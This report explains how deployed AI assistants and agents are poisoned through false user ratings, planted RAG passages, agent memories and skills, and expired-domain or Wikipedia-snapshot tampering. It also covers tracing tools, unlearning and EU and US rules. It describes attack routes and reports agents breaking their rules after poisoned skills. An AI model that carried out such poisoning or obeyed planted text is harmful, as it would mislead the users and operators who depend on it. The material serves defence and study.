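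Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that protected and unprotected agents are usually compared unfairly. Researchers make the protected agent finish its tasks alone but let the unprotected one take every action without asking, although real agents usually need a person's approval for risky steps. When risky steps required approval, an ordinary agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing any. With the same model, FIDES, an earlier design that tracks the origin of data much as CaMeL does, completed 50.1%, and the researchers' own design, Prudentia, completed 59.1%.

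Prudentia's planner has access to the policies and can prompt the user to approve a source instead of each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. Fewer prompts should also reduce careless clicking. But a user who approves a poisoned email approves everything in it, and the study assumed that users would approve the right actions and stop the harmful ones.

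### Filtering ratings before training

Much less evidence supports filters for dishonest ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* tested the attack without such filters, so the best evidence comes from other systems where people vote or leave reviews.

Account verification makes each extra account more expensive, for example by requiring a phone number or payment card. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studied Community Notes, the feature on X in which volunteers rate fact-checking notes. It estimated that an attack with ten accounts would cost $30.50, $30 of it for the accounts. Verification therefore raises an attacker's largest expense, but it also deters honest people who don't want to identify themselves, and attackers can still buy verified accounts.

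A cap limits how many ratings from one account reach the training data. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends caps for sites where people vote on which AI model is better, and suggests setting them at a level such as the median user's activity. Suppose an attacker wants to supply 250 ratings, a number chosen only for illustration. With a cap of 5, the attacker needs

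250 / 5 = 50 accounts

At the $3 per account estimated for Community Notes, that would cost $150.

The cap also discards honest feedback. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 honest users, 900 give 2 ratings each, 80 give 10 and 20 give 100, for a total of 4,600. With a cap of 5 ratings per user, the provider keeps 1,800 + 400 + 100 = 2,300 ratings, which is half of the total.

| Cap per account | Accounts needed for 250 false ratings | Honest ratings kept | False share if the attacker has enough accounts |
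|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4,600 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 25 | 2,800 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 50 | 2,300 | 9.8% |
| 2 (the median) | 125 | 2,000 | 11.1% |

Capping the number of ratings counted from each account works well against one person with one account. A cap of 5 cuts that person's share of the ratings from 5.2% to 0.2%. But the cap increases the share of false ratings from someone who can get 50 accounts, because it removes half the honest ratings and none of the false ones. The honest ratings it removes also come from the most active users, who may know the product best.

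How often the cap resets also matters. If a provider trained every five hours, as Cursor does, and reset the cap each time, a single account could supply 250 ratings in a little over ten days. It might be better to limit each account's ratings on the same subject, since an honest enthusiast probably rates answers on many subjects, while an attacker keeps rating answers on one.

Software can detect near-identical prompts by turning them into vectors, as a search index does, and looking for unusually tight groups across all accounts. The random-choice requests would form such a group. Thousands of sincere questions about a service failure would too, so a person would have to review the groups before deleting anything. Varying the wording makes the prompts harder to detect and didn't weaken the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*.

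A provider could also exclude ratings for responses whose words nearly all appear in the user's prompt, because these ratings are weak evidence of whether the model answers well. This rule targets the random-choice attack, in which the attacker writes both possible answers. But it would also remove honest ratings for proofreading or for finding a quotation in a document, where a good response repeats the user's text. It would miss prompts that lead the model to a false claim without stating it word for word.

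Both of these filters are recommendations, with no published rates for false alarms or missed attacks. Williams and colleagues did test filtering by content, with mixed results.

Removing suspicious accounts can leave very little feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined reviews of AI agents on three blockchains and flagged reviewers whose accounts had a common source of money. These made up 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Without their reviews, many agents had no valid rating. A common source of money doesn't prove fraud, so some of the removed reviews may have been honest.

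Another approach, which X has tried for Community Notes, is to recalculate a note's score using only the ratings X requested from contributors, so attackers can't all choose to rate the same note. An AI provider could similarly train only on ratings it had requested for randomly chosen responses. But it would lose most spontaneous feedback, and an attacker with many accounts would still receive some of the requests.

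### Testing a candidate checkpoint

The provider may still detect false ratings that pass every filter by testing the new checkpoint before release, but tests of general ability are unlikely to reveal them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, even the attack with direct access to the training data lowered the model's score on the short general-knowledge test only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

A simple calculation shows why. If a planted change affects one question in 10,000, the chance that a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions includes none of them is

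(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

Even if the test includes one, the score falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is less than the ordinary variation between checkpoints. Insecure code can also pass a test that only runs the program, because the program still works.

Targeted tests are more likely to catch these problems. A developer can automatically search generated code for known unsafe settings, which would have caught the planted flaw in *LLM Hypnosis*. For facts, the provider could ask the old and new checkpoints the questions that recent ratings were about, then have people review the answers that changed. This doesn't require a list of correct answers in advance, but the review takes time, which would be a problem for a company that releases a checkpoint every five hours.

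Test results also depend on the format of the questions. The false facts in *LLM Hypnosis* appeared mainly in multiple-choice tests, so a provider could raise a false alarm with multiple-choice questions or miss a change with another format. A model with a backdoor would pass any test that didn't contain the trigger phrase. Prompts taken from the feedback might include the phrase, because an attacker who plants a backdoor through ratings has to use the phrase in the prompts.

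## Recording data origins and undoing a bad input

When a bad input gets past every check, the operator has to find out where it came from and what it has affected. If the online shop deletes the draft page that promises 60 days but doesn't know that its assistant saved a note from that page, customers will keep getting the wrong answer.

### What a useful record contains

*Provenance* is a record of where data came from, who changed it and how it reached the system. For the draft page, a useful record would have these fields:

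| Field | Entry for the draft page | What the shop can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Shared drive, website folder | Find the file |
| Version | Second saved version | See whether an edit introduced the error |
| Time | Saved 3 February, indexed 4 February | Rule out answers from before that date |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the exact text | Find identical copies and notice later changes |
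| Approver | None | See that nobody vouched for the page |
| Transformations | Split into three passages, each turned into a vector | Delete the passages along with the file |
| Permitted uses | Website drafting only | Block its use in customer answers |
| Influence | Answers, memories and checkpoints that used it | Find what else needs repair |

A *content hash* is a short code calculated from a text or file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns data of any length into 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing one letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to construct different data with the same hash.

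The influence field is the hardest to maintain because it can grow with every answer. It is easier to store each new answer, memory entry and checkpoint with a list of its inputs. The shop can then search those lists for the draft page.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a common vocabulary for such links in 2013, called PROV. An *entity* in PROV is a thing, such as a file, a passage or a checkpoint. An *activity* is a process that uses or produces entities, such as an indexing run. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. In PROV's terms, the history of one wrong answer might look like this:

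- Indexing run 52 *used* the draft page.
- Passage 3 *was generated by* indexing run 52.
- Indexing run 52 *was associated with* the connector software.
- The connector software *acted on behalf of* the administrator.
- Answer 8841 *was derived from* passage 3.

An investigator can follow the links back from the answer to the draft page and the administrator who connected the drive, or forward from the page to every answer it influenced. PROV only standardises how to write the links down, so it can't supply one that the software failed to record. Lin and colleagues propose checking an agent's memory records for gaps by comparing them with a controlled run in which the testers know every write.

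### What signatures and inventories prove

Anyone who can edit a provenance record can falsify it, unless it has a digital signature. The signer creates the signature by combining the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since.

| Record | What it contains | What a valid signature proves | What can still be wrong |
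|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA content credentials | The origin and editing history of an image, video or document | The signer made these statements about this exact file | The statements or the content may be false |
| AI bill of materials | The models, datasets and software in a system | The signer declared this list | The list may be incomplete |
| Model signature | Hashes of a model's files | These are the files the publisher signed | The model may have learned from bad data |

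C2PA is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its credentials are attached to the file, but many programs remove them when converting or uploading it, so a missing credential is weak evidence of forgery.

SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for a bill of materials, were first used to inventory ordinary software and now cover models and datasets too. If researchers discover that a public dataset contains poisoned items, an operator with these inventories can quickly find the systems that depend on it. But the inventories usually list whole datasets, so they would not help the shop find a single draft page or a provider find a single rating. An unsigned inventory is also only a declaration by whoever wrote it.

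A model signature protects against someone swapping or altering the weights between the publisher and the user, but not against false ratings, because the developer would sign a checkpoint trained on them like any other.

A valid record therefore shows where data came from, but not whether it is true. If the shop's employee had signed the draft page, the signature would be valid and "60 days" would still be wrong. The signature would help the shop find out whom to ask about the page.

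### Web sources that change after approval

An operator that approves a web address approves only what the page contains that day, and the page's owner can later change it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied this problem in ten large image datasets. To avoid the cost and legal risk of distributing the images, the publishers release a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the listed addresses.

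An attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for no more than $60 a year. That may be far more than an attacker needs. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of a dataset, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domain names and logged incoming requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no evidence of such an attack.

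A hash detects the change. The publisher calculates a hash of each image when compiling the list, and the user's software calculates another after downloading. If

hash of the downloaded file ≠ hash in the list

the software discards the file. Publishers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them.

The check also rejects a lot of harmless material. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected about 62% of the images still available. Many websites had probably just resized or recompressed their pictures. *Perceptual* hashes tolerate these changes, but an attacker can design a harmful image that passes them.

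For web pages, an operator could hash the extracted text instead of the whole page, so that a new advertisement doesn't count as a change. If the hash doesn't match, the system could send the page back to its approver instead of blocking it permanently.

A hash doesn't help if the content was already false when the publisher calculated the hash. English Wikipedia releases a full copy of its articles twice a month, and Carlini and colleagues showed that a vandal can predict roughly when the software will copy a given article. If the vandal makes a false edit just before then, the released copy will include it even if editors reverse it minutes later, and every later download will match the hash. The researchers suggest holding each copy back while trusted editors correct it. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

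### Tracing an answer to documents and memories

For a RAG system, the most useful evidence is a log of the passages the model received with each question. The log narrows the search to a few passages, and staff can find the one that caused the answer by removing them one at a time and repeating the question.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a tool that automates this search. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the top five passages for the question and uses a language model to check whether each one pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It sets the flagged passages aside and retrieves more until it has five unflagged ones. This way it can find copies that ranked too low to affect the original answer but would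 move up once the shop deleted the others.

The researchers tested it on three kinds of attack and three document collections, with 50 reported errors for each combination. Its accuracy was 97.4–99.6%. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine passages and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones.

It did much worse against attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. In Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), *Who Taught the Lie?*, an overlapping team reports that RAGForensics missed 54–87% of the planted texts in four such attacks, probably because instructions inside the texts misled the model that judged them. Their newer tool, RAGOrigin, gives each suspect passage three scores:

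- how similar its vector is to the question's vector
- how well a language model can predict the question after reading the passage
- how likely that model is to give the wrong answer after reading only that passage

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and splits the passages into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. On the same two collections, it was right 97–100% of the time across nine attacks. After the researchers removed the passages it flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each search took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

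These figures come from the tools' developers and cover only texts that researchers had planted. RAGForensics should also find a draft added innocently, because it looks for text that supports the wrong answer, not signs of malice. But some wrong answers come from the model's training rather than a document. RAGForensics can test for this by removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the wrong answer stays the same, the passages probably didn't cause it.

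Both tools also depend on honest complaints. If a fraudster reported the correct answer, "30 days", as an error, the passage supporting that answer would be the official policy, so a person should check the complaint before the shop deletes anything.

Sometimes only one line of a useful document is wrong. *Needle-in-RAG (2026)* introduces a tool that hides small parts of a passage and reruns the question to find the words responsible for the error. The shop could then correct a single sentence in a wiki page and keep the rest. For whole datasets, the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable (2026)* describes hidden markers that let an owner detect that a RAG system is using the data without permission.

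Tracing is harder in an agent's memory because the software rewrites what it stores. For MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues separated original entries from later copies by comparing the memory before and after the session in which the agent read the planted text. They used an AI judge to identify the planted content because a search for the exact words would have missed the entries that paraphrased it or kept only part of it.

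A more direct method is to record which older entries and outside texts were in the model's input when it wrote each new entry. According to *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), existing libraries of agent skills don't keep this information.

### Estimating the influence of training data

Nobody can look up which training examples produced a model's answer, because every example changes the same weights. The ideal test would be to remove one example, train the model again and compare the answers. Since developers can't repeat a long training run for every example, researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*:

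influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the answer under investigation. The gradient g(z) is a list with one number per weight, showing how much the model's error on z would change if that weight moved slightly, and g(q) is the same list for the answer. H describes how the slope of the training error changes around the final weights, and H⁻¹ corrects for some weights moving more easily than others. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so all practical methods approximate it. The simplest method leaves H out and compares the two gradients by cosine similarity.

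The results are far less certain than those for retrieved passages. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights in which documents that supported a fact ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another study, an influence method was worse at finding such documents than an ordinary keyword search.

This is partly because the formula assumes training has reached a point where small changes to the model can't reduce the error any further, and large models rarely reach that point. Retraining with the data in a different random order can also change which examples seem to matter. Measuring the influence of single examples can miss the combined effect of a group. In the GPT-4o update, for instance, removing any one thumbs-up would presumably have made no visible difference.

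Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions more directly on small models. They trained one model on text that included examples of a particular fact or grammatical pattern and another on the same text with all those examples removed, and confirmed that only the first had learned it. They then checked whether influence functions pointed to those examples. On average, the highest-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern itself.

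*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution (2026)* describes a different test, which retrains models on random subsets of the data and checks whether the estimates predicted the retrained models' outputs. Attribution methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods (2026)* warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer should therefore treat a high influence score as a reason to examine a group of ratings, then train a small model without them to confirm the suspicion.

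### Removing bad data from an index or a memory

The method of removal depends on where the data is stored.

| Store | How to remove the bad data | What the operator may lose | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | Delete the source and its passages, or rebuild the index | Little | Copies in other folders |
| Agent memory | Delete the entry and everything derived from it | Harmless entries written with it in view | Copies with no recorded link |
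| Model weights | Restore an earlier checkpoint | Everything the model has learned since | Effects of earlier bad data |
| Model weights | Unlearning | Some of the model's other abilities | Part of the unwanted behaviour |

An index is the easiest to repair because each passage belongs to one file. The shop has to delete the source file as well as its passages, or the next update will add the passages back. It then has to check that the index has processed the deletion, since an incremental crawl can leave deleted files searchable. Rebuilding the whole index from an approved list takes longer but also removes passages whose source nobody recorded.

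Deleting the original entry from a memory often leaves its effects in place. In *SkillJack (2026)*, an agent turned records of poisoned tasks into reusable skills, which led it to break its rules in 10 of 25 test tasks. After the researchers deleted the original records, it still broke its rules in 8. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents (2026)* gives the example of a user who corrects a preference that an automated workflow has already copied. The repair has to follow the links between entries, wherever the software stores them.

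Shang and colleagues measured how much performance such a repair can recover. Their agent wrote new skills after each of five rounds of command-line tasks. Its success rate rose to 62.3% in the third round. It then fell to 50.0% in the fifth, without any attack, because some skills contained bad advice that later skills repeated. Removing the eight harmful original skills recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost. Also removing everything derived from them raised the recovery to 6.7 points. For example, one faulty skill about conflicting code changes had led to two more, which kept causing failures after the original was removed.

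With only 50 tasks, the exact sizes are uncertain. Shang and colleagues conclude that no later clean-up can restore the earlier performance, so operators must check skills before use. This seems too strong, because the skills are text and the model's weights never changed. Restoring a saved copy of the third-round library should bring back roughly the third-round result, though the agent would lose every useful skill it had written since.

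Deleting everything derived from a bad source can also remove a great deal of harmless memory. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, count a memory as derived from every text the model could see when writing it. This catches all possible copies, but it also catches memories that merely happened to be written alongside the bad text. If a memory had f messages in view and users delete each message with probability p, its chance of surviving is about

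(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are deleted, the probability that a memory survives is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 if it is based on four messages and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 if it is based on a hundred. The measurements matched this pattern, with a 1% deletion erasing 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions but only 3.8% when it processed four messages at a time. Processing smaller groups also gave better answers in the tests, so it seems preferable for most assistants. An operator can recover much of the loss by having the model rewrite the affected summaries from the remaining messages, which takes one model call per session or group of messages.

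Even a precise deletion may remove something useful. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning (2026)* describes a rule that an agent wrote for itself, half of it sound advice and half a reaction to irrelevant text. The agent used the rule in 75 of 80 test tasks and still got 56 of them right. Separating the two halves would require a record of where each clause came from.

### Restoring a checkpoint and unlearning

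Restoring an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, reliably removes anything the model learned after it. This requires a saved copy from before the bad data arrived and a record of which data went into each version. If a company released a checkpoint every five hours and discovered false ratings ten days after they arrived, it would have to go back 48 versions.

The company could then repeat the ten days of training without the false ratings, but it would not get the model it would have had if no one had submitted them. From the second version onwards, honest users were rating responses from a model that the false ratings had already changed.

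*Unlearning* means trying to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, without repeating the whole training. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model that used it. This guarantees that the example no longer affects the answers, but the method doesn't suit a single large language model trained on all the data.

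Most methods for language models instead train the finished model a little further, pushing it away from the unwanted data. These methods need less computation than full retraining, but it is hard to confirm that they worked. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of them in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), and none reliably removed the effects of poisoned data. Similarly, in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, contrary examples greatly weakened a planted behaviour but did not always eliminate it. Restoring a clean checkpoint is safer if the company has kept one.

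Unlearning also fails if the system can read the data again. A model that has unlearned the 60-day period will still repeat it when the search returns the draft page, so the operator has to remove the data from the index and the memory first.

### From a complaint to a repair

In an invented incident, the shop's assistant keeps a shared memory of facts about the shop. On 14 May a customer complains that the assistant promised 60 days, and that the shop then refused to take back a coat after 45. Staff work through the case as follows:

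1. **Find the answer.** The answer log for 2 May contains the customer's question, the reply, the model version, and identifiers for the five passages and one memory entry in the input. The passages all give 30 days. The memory entry gives 60.
2. **Confirm the cause.** Staff ask the question again several times with and without the memory entry. Without it, the assistant always answers "30 days".
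3. **Trace it back.** The entry's record shows that the software wrote it on 9 April, when summarising a session in which an employee had asked about the website. The input for that session included a passage from the draft page, which has no approver.
4. **Trace it forward.** The assistant wrote two more entries with the false one in view, including a procedure for handling refunds. The answer log shows that 37 replies used at least one of the three entries. Customers gave 21 of those replies a thumbs-up, and the shop has saved these ratings to tune its model.
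5. **Repair.** Staff delete the draft page, its passages and all three entries, and write a new refund procedure from the official policy. They also remove the 21 ratings from the training data and contact the 37 customers.
6. **Check.** Staff ask about returns in several different wordings and search the index and memory for other mentions of 60 days.

Each step depends on a log that the shop might not have kept.

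| Missing log | What happens instead |
|---|---|
| Inputs to each answer | Staff find the draft page in the index and blame it, but the memory entry keeps producing wrong answers |
| Origin of each memory entry | Staff delete the entry, but the draft page stays, and a later session may save the error again |
| Entries in view during each memory write | The refund procedure survives and still contains the 60-day period |
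| Answers linked to ratings | The 21 ratings enter the next training run |

The log of inputs matters most, because without it the investigation goes wrong from the start. Staff could run RAGForensics on the index, but it would not examine the memory. The log should also identify the exact version of each input. Otherwise, if an employee had corrected the entry on 10 May, the shop's log would now point to a harmless text.

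None of these repairs changes what has already happened outside the system. The shop still has to decide whether to honour the promise to the customer, and restoring an old copy of the memory would not reverse a refund or recall an email.

### The privacy cost of keeping records

The logs used to solve this case also show which customer asked what, which documents an employee opened and how each person rated the replies. They can become a second store of personal data that remains after the first is deleted. Ameur and colleagues found that when one version of the memory system Mem0 deleted a memory, it copied the memory's text into its history log.

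In the main experiment, the researchers deleted messages containing 71 secrets and then searched all the remaining files. After ordinary deletion, they recovered 70 secrets. They still recovered 67 after making the deleted messages permanently unreadable, because the assistant had repeated the secrets in other memories. Their system, LinEra, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. Destroying one message's key therefore makes all the memories derived from it unreadable, even in old backups. With LinEra, the researchers recovered no secrets. The links between memories remain visible, so someone who obtained the files could still see how much the assistant had derived from a given message.

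An operator can reduce the risk by logging identifiers and hashes instead of full texts. Lin and colleagues point out that a record of links doesn't have to preserve the deleted text. But a hash doesn't hide information that someone can guess. If a message contained only a five-digit door code, a computer could hash all 100,000 possibilities almost instantly and find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key doesn't leak.

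Restoring a backup can also bring back data that a user has since asked the operator to delete. Lin and colleagues therefore require that every deletion and change of access made after the backup still apply to the restored memory. The shop would need to keep a list of those deletions and protect that list too.

Deletion can also destroy evidence. A fraudster who planted a false policy through a chat could ask the shop to erase the conversation before anyone complained. If the shop kept the links and a keyed hash, it could still find and remove the affected memories, but it might no longer be able to show what the fraudster wrote.

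Short retention periods protect customers but limit how far back staff can investigate. In the shop's case, 35 days passed between the false memory entry and the complaint. If the shop deleted its logs after 30 days, staff would find the entry but not the session that created it. Keeping links and hashes longer than full conversations would be a reasonable compromise, subject to any legal minimum for keeping logs.

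## Laws, standards and duties after release

Staff at the online shop could trace the false refund promise because the shop had kept detailed logs. No general law requires every company with an AI system to keep such logs. Legal requirements depend mainly on the system's purpose, and the most detailed rules, in the European Union's AI Act, don't start until late 2027.

### What the AI Act covers, and from when

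The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some count as high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or marking exams. Others are part of products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. A shop's assistant that answers questions about returns is in neither group. The shop has to make clear to customers that they are talking to an AI, but the Act doesn't require the shop to log the answers or screen the documents behind them.

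EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and this covers false information that an AI assistant has stored about a customer. A company may also have to pay for its assistant's mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements.

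The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. All the rules in the table are binding.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Documentation and a public summary of training content for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
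| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards being finished. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

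Other high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years if its design didn't change. The amendments don't specify whether a new checkpoint or a new data source counts as a significant design change, which matters for a product that changes every month.

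### Errors, feedback loops and planted data

Article 15 contains the Act's most direct rules on bad inputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This wording would cover an out-of-date file even if nobody planted it deliberately.

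The article also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Suppose a recruitment tool ranks applicants from one university too highly. Recruiters interview and hire more of them, and the tool learns from those hires that the university produces good candidates. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops change the data, because the model's outputs influence its later inputs. The provider must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and deal with any loops that remain.

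The 2026 amendments allow companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in AI systems that aren't high-risk, where this is strictly necessary. The regulation cites systems whose outputs influence later inputs as a particular reason for allowing this. Companies must meet strict conditions, including deleting the data once they have corrected the bias.

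Article 15 requires a system to be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which the article describes as manipulation of the training data.

These rules fit some routes into a deployed system better than others. False ratings used for training nearly fit the article's description of data poisoning, although it is debatable whether a customer who rates answers dishonestly is an "unauthorised third party". A false policy in a search index doesn't change the training data, so it would have to fall under the broader duty to resist attempts to alter outputs. It is unclear whether an agent with frozen weights "continues to learn" when it saves memories. If it doesn't, the rule on feedback loops would not cover the copies of planted memories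 that agents made in MemoryDojo.

A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. It must still meet the rules on errors and feedback loops.

### Logs and monitoring

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and check how it is operating. Providers and deploying organisations must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for the shop to trace its false memory entry.

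The article is less specific about what to record. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the database that the system searched. A recruitment tool's log might satisfy the article without naming the passages or memory entries behind each ranking, so an investigator would know when the tool produced a bad ranking but not which passage or entry caused it.

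Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as the system is in use. The provider must have a written monitoring plan. The European Commission has to publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

The European Union postponed part of the Act but not Article 72, which has formally applied since August 2026. However, Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't start until December 2027, so it seems to have little practical effect before then.

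### When a change needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the requirements. A *substantial modification* after that requires a new assessment. The Act's definition amounts to

substantial modification = not planned in the first assessment AND (affects compliance OR changes the intended purpose)

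CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this test to a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series, so some CERRE members have an interest in a lenient reading. In the example, the personnel department also starts using the system to decide on promotions, and adds performance reviews, attendance records and a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together, these changes are probably substantial, because they add a purpose and data that the first assessment didn't cover.

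The outcome is less clear if the retailer makes a smaller change, such as retraining the system on the past year's applications, which might shift accuracy slightly between demographic groups. The retailer could also alter the ranking without new data or code by changing the scoring weights in the vendor's settings. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model, which could change the results more than anything the retailer did.

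For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned, assessed and documented in advance aren't substantial modifications, as long as they stay within the limits of that assessment. The table shows how the test applies to the three kinds of change that matter most for unapproved data. CERRE discusses sources and retraining, and the row on memory extends the same reasoning.

| Change to a recruitment system | Probably no new assessment | New assessment more likely |
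|---|---|---|
| Adding a source | More applications of the kind already assessed | Attendance records that the assessment never covered |
| Saving a memory | One entry of a kind that the provider assessed in advance | Switching on an unassessed shared memory that affects rankings |
| Issuing a checkpoint | Planned retraining with results inside the documented limits | An unplanned model swap that changes accuracy for some groups |

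Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly in the first assessment. For most uses on the high-risk list other than biometrics, the provider does that assessment itself, so no outsider approves how broad the description is before release.

A series of small updates can also leave a system behaving quite differently from the version originally assessed, even if no single update counts as a substantial modification. A system updated every five hours, like Cursor's coding model, would go through about 1,750 versions a year. CERRE suggests periodically checking whether such updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it notes the extra work this would cause.

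Such a check on one system could still miss effects on another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and a second uses the score to set its alarm thresholds afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its scores, which makes them more accurate for elderly patients. The second system may now miss patients who are getting worse, although it hasn't been changed and the update to the first wasn't substantial.

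The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE thinks an A/B test that gives some users of an existing high-risk service a new version could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. This classification determines whether the provider needs a new assessment before the test or only before the full release.

The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. CERRE suggests that the office borrow from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, in which one factor is whether a software update opens new routes for attack. By that standard, indexing a few more internal policies would usually be a smaller change than indexing customers' support tickets, because tickets let outsiders add text to the index.

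### The American approach to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for later changes when it authorises a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Congress confirmed the FDA's power to approve these plans in 2022.

In guidance for AI devices finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that such a *predetermined change control plan* have three parts: a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, its methods for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing each version, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The guidance is voluntary, but a manufacturer that relies on an authorised plan must follow that plan.

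For example, a hospital may replace its X-ray machines, and the new images may differ from those the model was trained on. A manufacturer could plan for this by promising to retrain the model on images from new machines and to release the new version only if it still detects at least, say, 95% of fractures in a fixed test set. Using the model to look for tumours would go beyond the device's intended use and need a separate application.

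The EU's exception for planned changes works in a similar way, but the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer relies on it. That makes it harder to write a plan so vague that it permits almost anything. These plans suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee and measure, such as scheduled retraining. They wouldn't work for a general assistant that reads new web pages every minute, because nobody can describe those pages in advance.

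### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them.

| Company and year | The FTC's complaint | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of its photo app about facial recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | Those photos, and the models it had developed with users' photos |
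| WW International, 2022 | Collected children's data in a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Ring, 2023 | Let staff view customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and other products derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used facial recognition in its shops without reasonable safeguards | The images, and models developed from them |

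Each order binds only the company it names. The orders penalize companies for how they obtained or used data, whether or not the data was accurate. An outdated refund policy or false ratings from a fraudster would therefore be unlikely to lead to such an order. A provider that promised not to train on certain chats and then did so would be at greater risk of one.

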